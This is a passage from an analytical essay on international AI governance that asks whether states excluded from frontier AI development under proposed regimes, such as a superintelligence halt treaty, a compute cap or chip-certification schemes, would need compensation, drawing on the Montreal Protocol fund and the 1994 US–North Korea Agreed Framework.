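A service compensates an excluded state only to the extent that it improves on what the state could have bought in the race. If the mid-sized state could have had an AI model for 5 billion dollars a year in the race and gets the same model for 4 billion under the regime, its compensation is worth 1 billion a year, not 5. A leading state could easily overstate the compensation it provides by counting the full value of its exports.

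Benefit sharing would be intractable if it depended on companies and governments acting against their own interests, since the record on foreign aid suggests that many would not. Even willing payers would have to decide whether states should get equal shares or shares based on population, and who should distribute the benefits where government is weak. Under the party-by-party test, each state would get what it needs to be as well off as in the race, which answers the first question. A large, poor country that never planned a frontier programme might therefore get nothing. People who want to share AI's benefits to reduce poverty would object, but reducing poverty is a separate aim from repairing the harm done by the regime.

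### Compensation that raises the risk

Some forms of compensation could increase the danger the regime is meant to reduce. Clare and colleagues warn that sharing computing power or models could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Sharing them could also bring more developers to the frontier, and the added competition might push companies to cut short their safety tests.

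Suppose that the leading state compensates the mid-sized state with computing power worth 6.8 to it, and that this raises the risk under the regime from 2 to 3 per cent. The extra risk lowers the leading state's average payoff by 10 and the adopter's by 1, which is more than the mid-sized state was supposed to gain on average. The mid-sized state would still be 0.9 worse off than in the race, because it shares the extra risk. A cash payment of the same value would have been far better for everyone.

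Money and shared technology also affect the incentive to race differently. A state that expects a share of the proceeds loses less by falling behind, so it has less reason to race. Shared technology may have that effect too, but it also gives a lagging state a better chance of overtaking the leader. Clare and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which this leads the lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

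*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a concern that states might find it harder to agree on the responsible use of computing power if many of them had large amounts of it. Policymakers might prefer to keep it in countries whose governments are strong enough to prevent misuse. But strong governments are more common in rich countries, so this would tend to deny computing power as compensation to poorer countries, including some that could manage it well.

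Some safety measures require advanced AI or help to advance it, a problem that *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, calls "safety-capability entanglement". A system that finds weaknesses in a country's power grid so that engineers can repair them could also help an attacker find them. The leading states might therefore have to withhold some of the defensive help that would best compensate an excluded state for its loss of security.

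Safeguards could reduce these dangers. Cloud companies could check that customers were not using shared computing power to train high-risk models, and developers could offer a model online without releasing its parameters. Controls built into the chips might do more, but they need further research. But a state that accepts foreign monitoring gives up some independence, and lost independence may be part of why it wanted compensation.

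*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining redistribution of economic gains and technology transfer, including training and support, with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It also discusses what countries need before they can use shared AI. If a leading state paid for electricity and engineers before sending computing power, less of that computing power's value would probably be wasted.

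Some of the options carry little risk. Clare and colleagues recommend starting with internet connections and with specialised AI for health, farming and public services. These would help a country harmed mainly by poor access to AI, but would do much less for one that had lost a frontier laboratory and the influence it expected the laboratory to bring.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Sharing benefits leaves the balance of power between the giver and the receiver roughly as it was, while sharing power changes it. Cheap access to a model that the supplier can switch off is a shared benefit. A vote on which systems the leading states may build and a copy of a frontier model's parameters are both shared power. The two can overlap, because a large income that nobody can take back would also make a state more powerful.

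Most of the money and services in the table above provide benefits rather than power, so they don't directly replace a state's lost bargaining power or independence. If no amount of money would make up for that loss, the formula for t has no solution. A promise of protection may not help either if it comes from the state that the excluded state's people fear.

Leading states could also make an excluded state's position worse by sharing benefits. Clare and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. First, a leading state could restrict technologies that the market would otherwise have spread, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for concessions. Accepting would leave the excluded state better off than under continued restriction but worse off than in the race. Second, a fair arrangement might become coercive once hospitals, schools and ministries depended on a supplier that could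 threaten to cut them off.

History gives excluded states some reason for concern. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that international benefit sharing has rarely corrected imbalances of power. For example, poorer countries have given researchers access to genetic resources but have usually not received the resulting medical products. Space exploration, which the UN says should benefit all humankind, has done little for most poorer countries' economies. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI to follow the same pattern unless countries with market power, such as India, bargain for better terms.

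Geopolitical rivalry makes sharing power even harder. Clare and colleagues expect governments to resist sharing most strongly when AI is most strategically important, which is also when exclusion would do the most harm. A leading state might pay 68 billion dollars a year and still refuse to let anyone else vote on its AI programme.

If the leading states did agree to share decisions, they could decide by consensus, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls a straightforward way to run a joint AI project. But every member would then have a veto, so a single government could delay an urgent safety decision or demand payment for its agreement. Using different voting rules for different decisions would avoid some of this. Excluded states could have equal votes on how large the compensation should be, who receives it and whether inspectors have treated a country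 fairly, while a smaller group decided whether to shut down a dangerous training run. This would restore some of the standing that excluded states had lost without slowing the response to an emergency.

### Keeping the promise after others have complied

The mid-sized state would have to close its laboratory at the start, while the leading state would pay over many years. Over that time, the leading state would grow stronger and the mid-sized state would lose the ability to restart its programme. If the leading state then stopped paying, the mid-sized state could be more vulnerable than if it had never relied on the payments.

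At first the leading state would have a selfish reason to pay, because it would lose 20, about three times the average cost of the payments, if the mid-sized state openly ignored the ban. Ten years later, with its researchers gone, the mid-sized state might be able to raise the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. That would cost the leading state 1, so it would save money by stopping the payments.

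An excluded state that foresaw this would ask for more. Suppose it expects its loss to last 20 years, with a 10 per cent chance each year that the leading state stops paying for good. On average it would receive about 8 of the 20 annual payments, so each would have to be about 17 instead of 6.8 to make the bargain fair. Offering better guarantees of payment would cost the leading state much less than promising larger payments.

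Ordinary guarantees might fail if the leading state became far stronger than everyone else. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might reassure other countries if it had AI systems that could easily overpower them. One possibility is to write respect for their sovereignty into the specifications its AI systems are supposed to follow. But current training methods sometimes fail to make systems behave as intended, and other governments would have to verify that the specification was in use. The United States might also worry that the ability to make such commitments would help adversaries coerce it.

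A safer arrangement would ask the excluded states to take less on trust, for example by proceeding in stages. The mid-sized state could close its laboratory over ten years and receive each year's payment before taking the next step, so that neither side ever got far ahead of the other. It could also keep the equipment in storage so that it could restart if payments stopped. But a laboratory that can restart quickly is still a danger, and the regime would reduce the risk by less in the early years.

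The leading state could also pay in advance. To provide 68 billion dollars a year indefinitely from a fund that earned 4 per cent above inflation, it would have to set aside about 1.7 trillion dollars, or 17 per cent of its annual income. Few governments would do that. A fund covering five years of payments would need only about 340 billion dollars, and would give the mid-sized state time to rebuild its programme or find other suppliers. The fund would have to be held where the leading states could not seize it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly 300 billion dollars of its central bank's reserves, which shows how easily states can block money held under their own laws.

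The fund could also hold shares in AI companies. Clare and colleagues describe a multilateral version of an "AI Growth Bond", in which a public body would buy shares and distribute the dividends internationally. Dividends would tend to be larger if AI proved more valuable, which is when an excluded state would have given up the most. But a strict cap could also reduce the companies' profits, so shares would protect the state best under a regime that let the leading developers keep growing.

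Finally, the excluded states' duties could depend on the payments, so that a state would no longer have to comply if it wasn't paid. The leading states would then have a reason to pay, but only if the excluded states could still do something that matters to the leading states. A general undertaking to share benefits in good faith, like the one in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), doesn't give an unpaid state the right to stop complying.

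### The ozone fund and the North Korean reactors

Governments have tried both kinds of guarantee before. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that states may trust treaty terms more if similar terms have worked, and two earlier agreements show what helped and what went wrong.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries objected that they would have to give up cheap refrigerants after richer countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. The fund might pay to convert a refrigerator factory's production line. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so the fact that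 China and India joined doesn't by itself show that the money covered their losses.

According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors had pledged 5.14 billion dollars by 2025, of which the fund had approved 4.49 billion for spending and paid out 3.90 billion. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, and 86 per cent of them were complete. Most projects are small. The Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025) reports that the fund approved 286 projects that year for 138.2 million dollars, an average of less than half a million each. Small projects let recipients get something useful soon and let donors see results before paying much.

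The protocol also gives recipients some power. Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. If a developing country reports that it cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived, the other parties may not begin proceedings against it until they have met to consider the problem.

However, the payments remain a political decision. Every three years an expert panel estimates how much developing countries need, and the parties then agree on a budget. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, the panel's estimate for 2027 to 2029 was between 1.23 and 1.69 billion dollars. In November 2026 the parties settled on 695 million, which is 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need and down from 965 million for the previous three years. Only 360 million of this was new money, allAfrica reports, and the rest was unspent funds from earlier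 budgets. The donors had never promised to follow the panel's advice, and the unspent money suggests that some projects were slow to use their funds. Even so, an excluded state could expect an AI fund to face similar cuts.

Incremental costs were a reasonable measure for ozone because factories could switch to other chemicals and go on making refrigerators. An excluded state could switch to foreign AI systems, and a fund could pay the extra cost, but the state would still lose the profits, influence and independence it had expected from its own. The 68 billion dollars a year for one mid-sized state in the example is also about 13 times the total that donors have pledged to the ozone fund since 1991. Such a fund is therefore a better model for compensating many states with small losses than a few with large ones.

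The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea was closer to compensating a state for giving up a single programme. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon, stop building two larger ones and eventually dismantle all three. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons material, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and a target date of 2003. Until the first light-water reactor was running, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

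The US Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, and some deliveries arrived late. The consortium building the new reactors did not pour the first concrete until August 2002 and finished neither. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

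Late delivery alone doesn't explain the failure, since North Korea had been pursuing another route to the bomb. The plutonium freeze also held for about eight years, a substantial achievement. But the agreement left most of its benefits to the end. North Korea would get no electricity from the new reactors until they were finished, and in the meantime it kept its old reactor and about 8,000 spent fuel rods that contained plutonium. Keeping them protected North Korea if the others didn't deliver, but also let it return quickly to making weapons material.

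The same problem would arise if a leading state promised to build data centres over ten years in exchange for closing a laboratory. Smaller annual deliveries would give the excluded state a continuing reason to comply. Inspectors would also have to look for secret programmes, because compensating a state for closing a known laboratory doesn't remove its reason to build another.

### Who should pay

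In the three-state example, the leading state could easily cover the mid-sized state's loss by itself. If the two states that gain split the payment in proportion to their gains, the leading state would pay 6.1 and the adopter 0.6. Splitting it in proportion to how much their people have would give the same result, because the added safety is worth 8 per cent of what each has.

The adopter could object to paying at all, because it never built the systems that put it at risk. Under a rule based on who creates the danger, only states with frontier programmes would pay. Blomquist and colleagues similarly argue that broad cooperation on safety must not weaken the accountability of the states and developers with the most power to make AI safe. But if those states' payments were not enough, a rich adopter would find it harder to refuse, since it also gains from the restrictions.

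Collecting from one or two states is also simpler. If 20 adopters shared the bill, each would be tempted to hold back and let the others pay. Blomquist and colleagues point to the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members gain enough from a shared benefit to provide it whether or not anyone else helps. The leading state is in that position.

How the United States and China would split contributions depends heavily on the rule used. On the UN's scale for sharing its regular budget, which is based mainly on national income, the United States pays 22 per cent and China about 20, so they would contribute almost equally. If they paid according to the computing power each has acquired since 2022, the American share would be about seven times China's, on Epoch AI's estimates. The United States would therefore prefer the UN scale, while China would prefer contributions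 based on computing power.

A charge based on computing power would rise with the part of the frontier that each state keeps for itself. It would also be fairly easy to check, because inspectors would probably need to count advanced chips anyway. But it would charge a careful developer as much as a reckless one, and would fall on harmless uses of AI unless the rules exempted them.

Added safety brings in no revenue, so the leading state would have to fund compensation by taxing its people or its AI companies. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) estimates that raising the public's share of AI profits from a low level to about a third could do as much to fund broad transfers as a large advance in AI. Full nationalisation would add less, especially if AI were expensive to deploy or make safe. Governments could collect the money through taxes or by owning shares, as Singapore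 and Abu Dhabi do. The paper also finds that opening a concentrated AI market to competition might be fairer but could reduce the profits available to share.

A restrictive regime would often create that concentrated market by licensing only a few developers. Taxing their extra profits would be a natural way to fund compensation, although some of those profits would come from customers in the excluded states. Lower prices would compensate those customers directly, without sending the money through two governments. For losses that lower prices can't repair, the tax revenue would have to go into a fund. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. A fund that compensated excluded states would need different rules from an ordinary development fund, because its largest payments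 might go to fairly rich countries that had given up the most.

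## How current AI proposals fare on each test

Whether a real regime would need a compensation fund depends on whom it restricts, who makes its decisions and what it promises everyone else. Published proposals differ considerably on all three points, and governments have so far agreed to very few restrictions on anyone.

### A halt run by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop all states from building superintelligence until they could do so safely, which might take decades. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

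The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese open-weight model, took about four times as many. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 leading AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same computing power.

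The mid-sized state would have to give up its programme under these rules, but American and Chinese companies would have to give up theirs too. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would forgo useful AI systems, end the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think it is worth pursuing because a race would be more dangerous. They compare the treaty with the race baseline, but they weigh everyone's losses together, as the aggregate test does.

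The aggregate and party-by-party tests are less likely to disagree when a halt also binds the leading states. Under the complete halt described earlier, the leading state and the mid-sized state each lose 15 per cent of their value, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 2 per cent. The result depends on the risk of catastrophe in the race.

| Risk in the race | Leading state | Adopter | Mid-sized state | Total |
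|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −67 | +8 | −6.7 | −65.7 |
| 20% | +33 | +18 | +3.3 | +54.3 |

The halt fails both tests if the chance that AI turns out catastrophically is 10 per cent, and passes both if it is 20 per cent. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, gave an estimate of 20 per cent in 2023.

Scher and colleagues write that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. By the earlier break-even calculation, however, a halt that reduced a state's value by more than 10 per cent would need further justification, such as the value of future generations. Scher and colleagues could also appeal to a higher estimate of the risk, since they think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. If the race carried a 50 per cent risk and the treaty cut it to 2 per cent, a state could lose nearly half its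 value and still come out ahead, so almost every state would gain without compensation.

The length of the halt matters too. Suppose that going without more advanced AI lowered a country's annual growth by half a percentage point, that income measured everything its people value, and that every year counted equally. Cutting the risk from 10 to 2 per cent would then make up for a halt of up to about 35 years.

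The draft gives excluded states very little say. An Executive Council would set policy, and its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. They would also choose which other states could attend their debates. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". A state with no leverage would therefore be left out, however much the rules harmed it. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it might declare itself bound without ever becoming a party, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

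Even states that are well behind may need to be restricted, because they could catch up while the leaders pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next country did. This concern applies much more to the mid-sized state, which has a real AI programme, than to a country that only wants to adapt existing models.

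In return, parties could keep using existing AI systems, and the council could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology. But excluded states would also have today's systems in the race, so continued access limits their loss without compensating them. Scher and colleagues also suggest encouraging states to join with security and access to AI infrastructure, and with economic sanctions where stronger incentives are necessary. The draft denies states outside the treaty the most important AI hardware "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". These measures all help secure signatures, but a state that has lost its chip supply might sign in exchange for much less than would make it as well off as in the race.

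Powerful states are better protected. Scher and colleagues expect permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other countries with large economic and military resources, to join only if the treaty serves their interests. So the treaty would have to meet something close to Posner and Weisbach's principle for those states, but weaker states might not be able to insist on that.

### A cap signed by NATO members and China

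Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines a regime with more founders, in which the members of NATO and China sign an agreement that caps the computing power used to train an AI system. Some states with much less, but not negligible, ability to develop frontier AI may stay out. Finke expects the signatories to press them to join, because the risk threatens all of humanity and not only the states that develop AI. This shared risk is a reason to want every state to join, but it doesn't show that every state would gain.

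The set of excluded states would change. Canada and France would be signatories, though they might still have less influence than the United States and China. South Korea could be excluded because it is not in NATO, even though it came third in Stanford HAI's count of notable AI models in 2025. Japan and India could also be excluded.

States would probably lose less under a cap on computing power alone than under Scher and colleagues' treaty because, as Finke notes, AI would continue to improve through better data and algorithms. For the same reason, the cap would make the world less safe than a complete halt would, if the halt worked. Finke also makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that signatories would have little besides their reputations to deter them from cheating. If the cap cut the risk only from 10 to 8 per cent, the added safety would make up for a loss of no more than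 about 2 per cent of a state's value.

Finke mainly discusses how such an agreement should end. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify when AI development could safely resume. States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A fixed period would help excluded states if it kept their losses from building up, but the conditions set afterwards might be hard to meet. None of the comparable treaties Finke surveyed, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end.

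Finke proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawal. It is meant to give signatories enough time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement has bought enough chips to match the leading signatories and begun building the facilities. An outsider that caught up might therefore end the cap and restart the race, losing the added safety without gaining a lead. One of Finke's criteria for exit conditions is that they preserve sovereignty, but this means the sovereignty of the signatories, who might otherwise break the rules or refuse to join.

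It is unclear from the scenario how an excluded state would fare. Given the growth Finke expects from unrestricted AI, the cap could be expensive for states inside and outside the agreement. Whether it passes either test depends on how much of that growth would still occur under the cap, and on how much safety the cap could provide without a ban on research.

### Chips in exchange for regulation

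Two other proposals would let more states continue developing frontier AI if they regulated it. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, which Lawfare published in 2024, is named after Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. It proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, and preventing non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, for example by controlling exports of AI hardware.

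Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would certify each country's rules on frontier AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear safeguards. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

Under either proposal, the mid-sized state might be able to keep its laboratory. Suppose regulation took 3 points from the 100 it would have in a safe race, and the regime cut the risk from 10 to 5 per cent. Its expected value would rise from 90 to about 92. If it could not obtain certification and lost 10 points instead of 3 because it had no new chips, its expected value would fall to 85.5. Whether a state gains or loses could therefore depend on who runs the certification and whether poorer countries get help to meet its standards.

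In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe gives priority in sharing benefits to states that would not benefit by default. But the states that lose most from a regime may be fairly rich, so this priority could leave their losses uncompensated. The proposal would then fail the party-by-party test.

Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs in a joint project. If frontier training could happen nowhere else, a country outside the alliance might get its chips but lose its chance to reach the frontier. That country would find the agreement on chips fairly easy to accept by itself, but might find it harder to accept both institutions together.

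### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

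Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next formal round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

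Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the US and Chinese governments to set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but not to discuss comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country might trigger a notice. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

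An incident channel restricts no one. Like the weak safety agreement described earlier, it would pass both the aggregate and the party-by-party test if it made an accidental crisis even slightly less likely, because no state would give anything up for the added safety. Other states still have no part in the dialogue. This would matter more if the two governments began to negotiate limits on everyone's AI, or used the dialogue to agree on which chips and models other countries could have.

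### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement in which the leaders of more than 20 countries and the European Commission asked for stronger control of frontier AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026).

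The leaders want AI companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

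Most of the companies that these rules would restrict are in the United States and China, so states that other regimes might exclude are asking for limits on the leading states. The signatories would gain safety and lose little, apart from some delay in getting new models. The leading states would give up more. Even so, if testing reduced a leading state's value by 1 per cent, a cut in risk from 10 to 9 per cent would just about make up for it. The proposal could therefore pass both tests, but nobody can tell until governments decide on the rules.

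The leaders add that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. They want countries in every region to have scientific expertise and trustworthy ways to evaluate AI systems. This concern for fairness compares countries with one another, while the party-by-party test compares each country with its own position in the race. A regime could therefore widen the gap while every country gained, or slow AI everywhere and leave every country worse off without widening the gap.

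The signatures are better evidence of what governments want than signatures on a finished regime would be, because no leading state had threatened to cut off the chips of those who refused to sign. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* quotes Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explaining that his country wants to use AI for its people's benefit, but that the risks cross borders and safeguards require international cooperation. Still, signing a non-binding statement requires very little of a government, and it doesn't show that Singapore, or any other signatory, would accept a ban on its own frontier programme.

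### Being worse off and having no say

Excluded states can object that a regime makes them worse off, or that others made the rules without them. A recent example of the first kind of harm is a rule the US government announced on 16 November 2026, which requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres abroad, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so a Malaysian data-centre company could face delays that an American competitor in Malaysia would avoid.

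But this rule is part of the AI race, not of a regime to prevent one. The rule's harm to Malaysia therefore belongs in the race baseline against which we judge a proposed regime, which makes the race less attractive to Malaysia and a regime easier to justify. An agreement like Belfield's might leave the country better off if it replaced licences issued at Washington's discretion with oversight by an international agency that followed published standards. If the agreement kept the licences and added new restrictions, Malaysia would have a complaint against the regime only for the additional loss.

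The Jansatta editorial's worry about India being tied to one foreign supplier is also about material loss. India's long-standing objection to the NPT, which it has never joined, is about equal standing. Its governments have called the treaty discriminatory because it recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids other members to acquire such weapons. A country could make this complaint even if the treaty had made it safer. A similar complaint would be strongest against an AI regime whose leading states kept developing frontier systems. If a halt bound those states too, the complaint would mainly concern their vetoes. We can't tell from India's absence from the Call for Control which of these objections, if any, its government holds.

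South Africa and Kenya did sign. For countries without frontier programmes, the proposal to spread scientific expertise and evaluation is relevant to both complaints, because it could help them use AI safely and would let them judge for themselves whether a regime was reducing the risk. China has also presented itself as supporting a wider say for other countries. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI "for good and for all", and said the UN should have a central role in a fairer system of governance (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). A bilateral council with two vetoes, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would be hard to reconcile with that position.

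A remedy for one complaint may do nothing for the other. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, a state might be better off than it would be in an AI race and still have foreign inspectors decide whether its universities could train a medium-sized model. Conversely, a vote in a UN body would not by itself replace the income a Malaysian company lost because it could not get chips.

### The proposals side by side

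The table uses the two tests on which people most often disagree.

| Proposal | Who is restricted | Who decides | What other states are promised | Aggregate test | Party-by-party test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty to halt superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | Everyone, including the leading states | The United States and China at first, each with a veto | Continued use of existing AI, some exemptions, and access to infrastructure | In the example, fails at a 10% risk in the race and passes at 20% | In the example, the same for parties, but a state cut off from chips could lose at either risk |
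| Cap by NATO members and China (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*) | Signatories, with pressure on others to sign | The signatories, and an organisation they set up | A fixed first period, after which the limits might be relaxed | Undecided, because the added safety may be small | Undecided, and a cut in risk from 10 to 8% covers a loss of only about 2% |
| *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe) | Frontier developers in member states, and non-members that need chips | The United States and its allies | A share of AI's benefits, especially for states that would otherwise miss out | Passes if regulation lowers the risk by more than it costs | Probably passes for members, but may fail for non-members |
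| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | States without certified regulation | An international agency | Advanced chips for states that regulate | Passes if regulation lowers the risk by more than it costs | Fails if a state that cannot get certified loses more from having no chips than it gains in safety |
| US–China dialogue | Nobody so far | The United States and China | Nothing specific | Passes if it lowers the risk at all | Passes if it lowers the risk at all |
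| Call for Control | Mainly companies in the United States and China | UN members, if they create an institution | Access to expertise and evaluation, and no wider gap in benefits | Undecided until governments agree on rules | Undecided, but likely to pass for most signatories |
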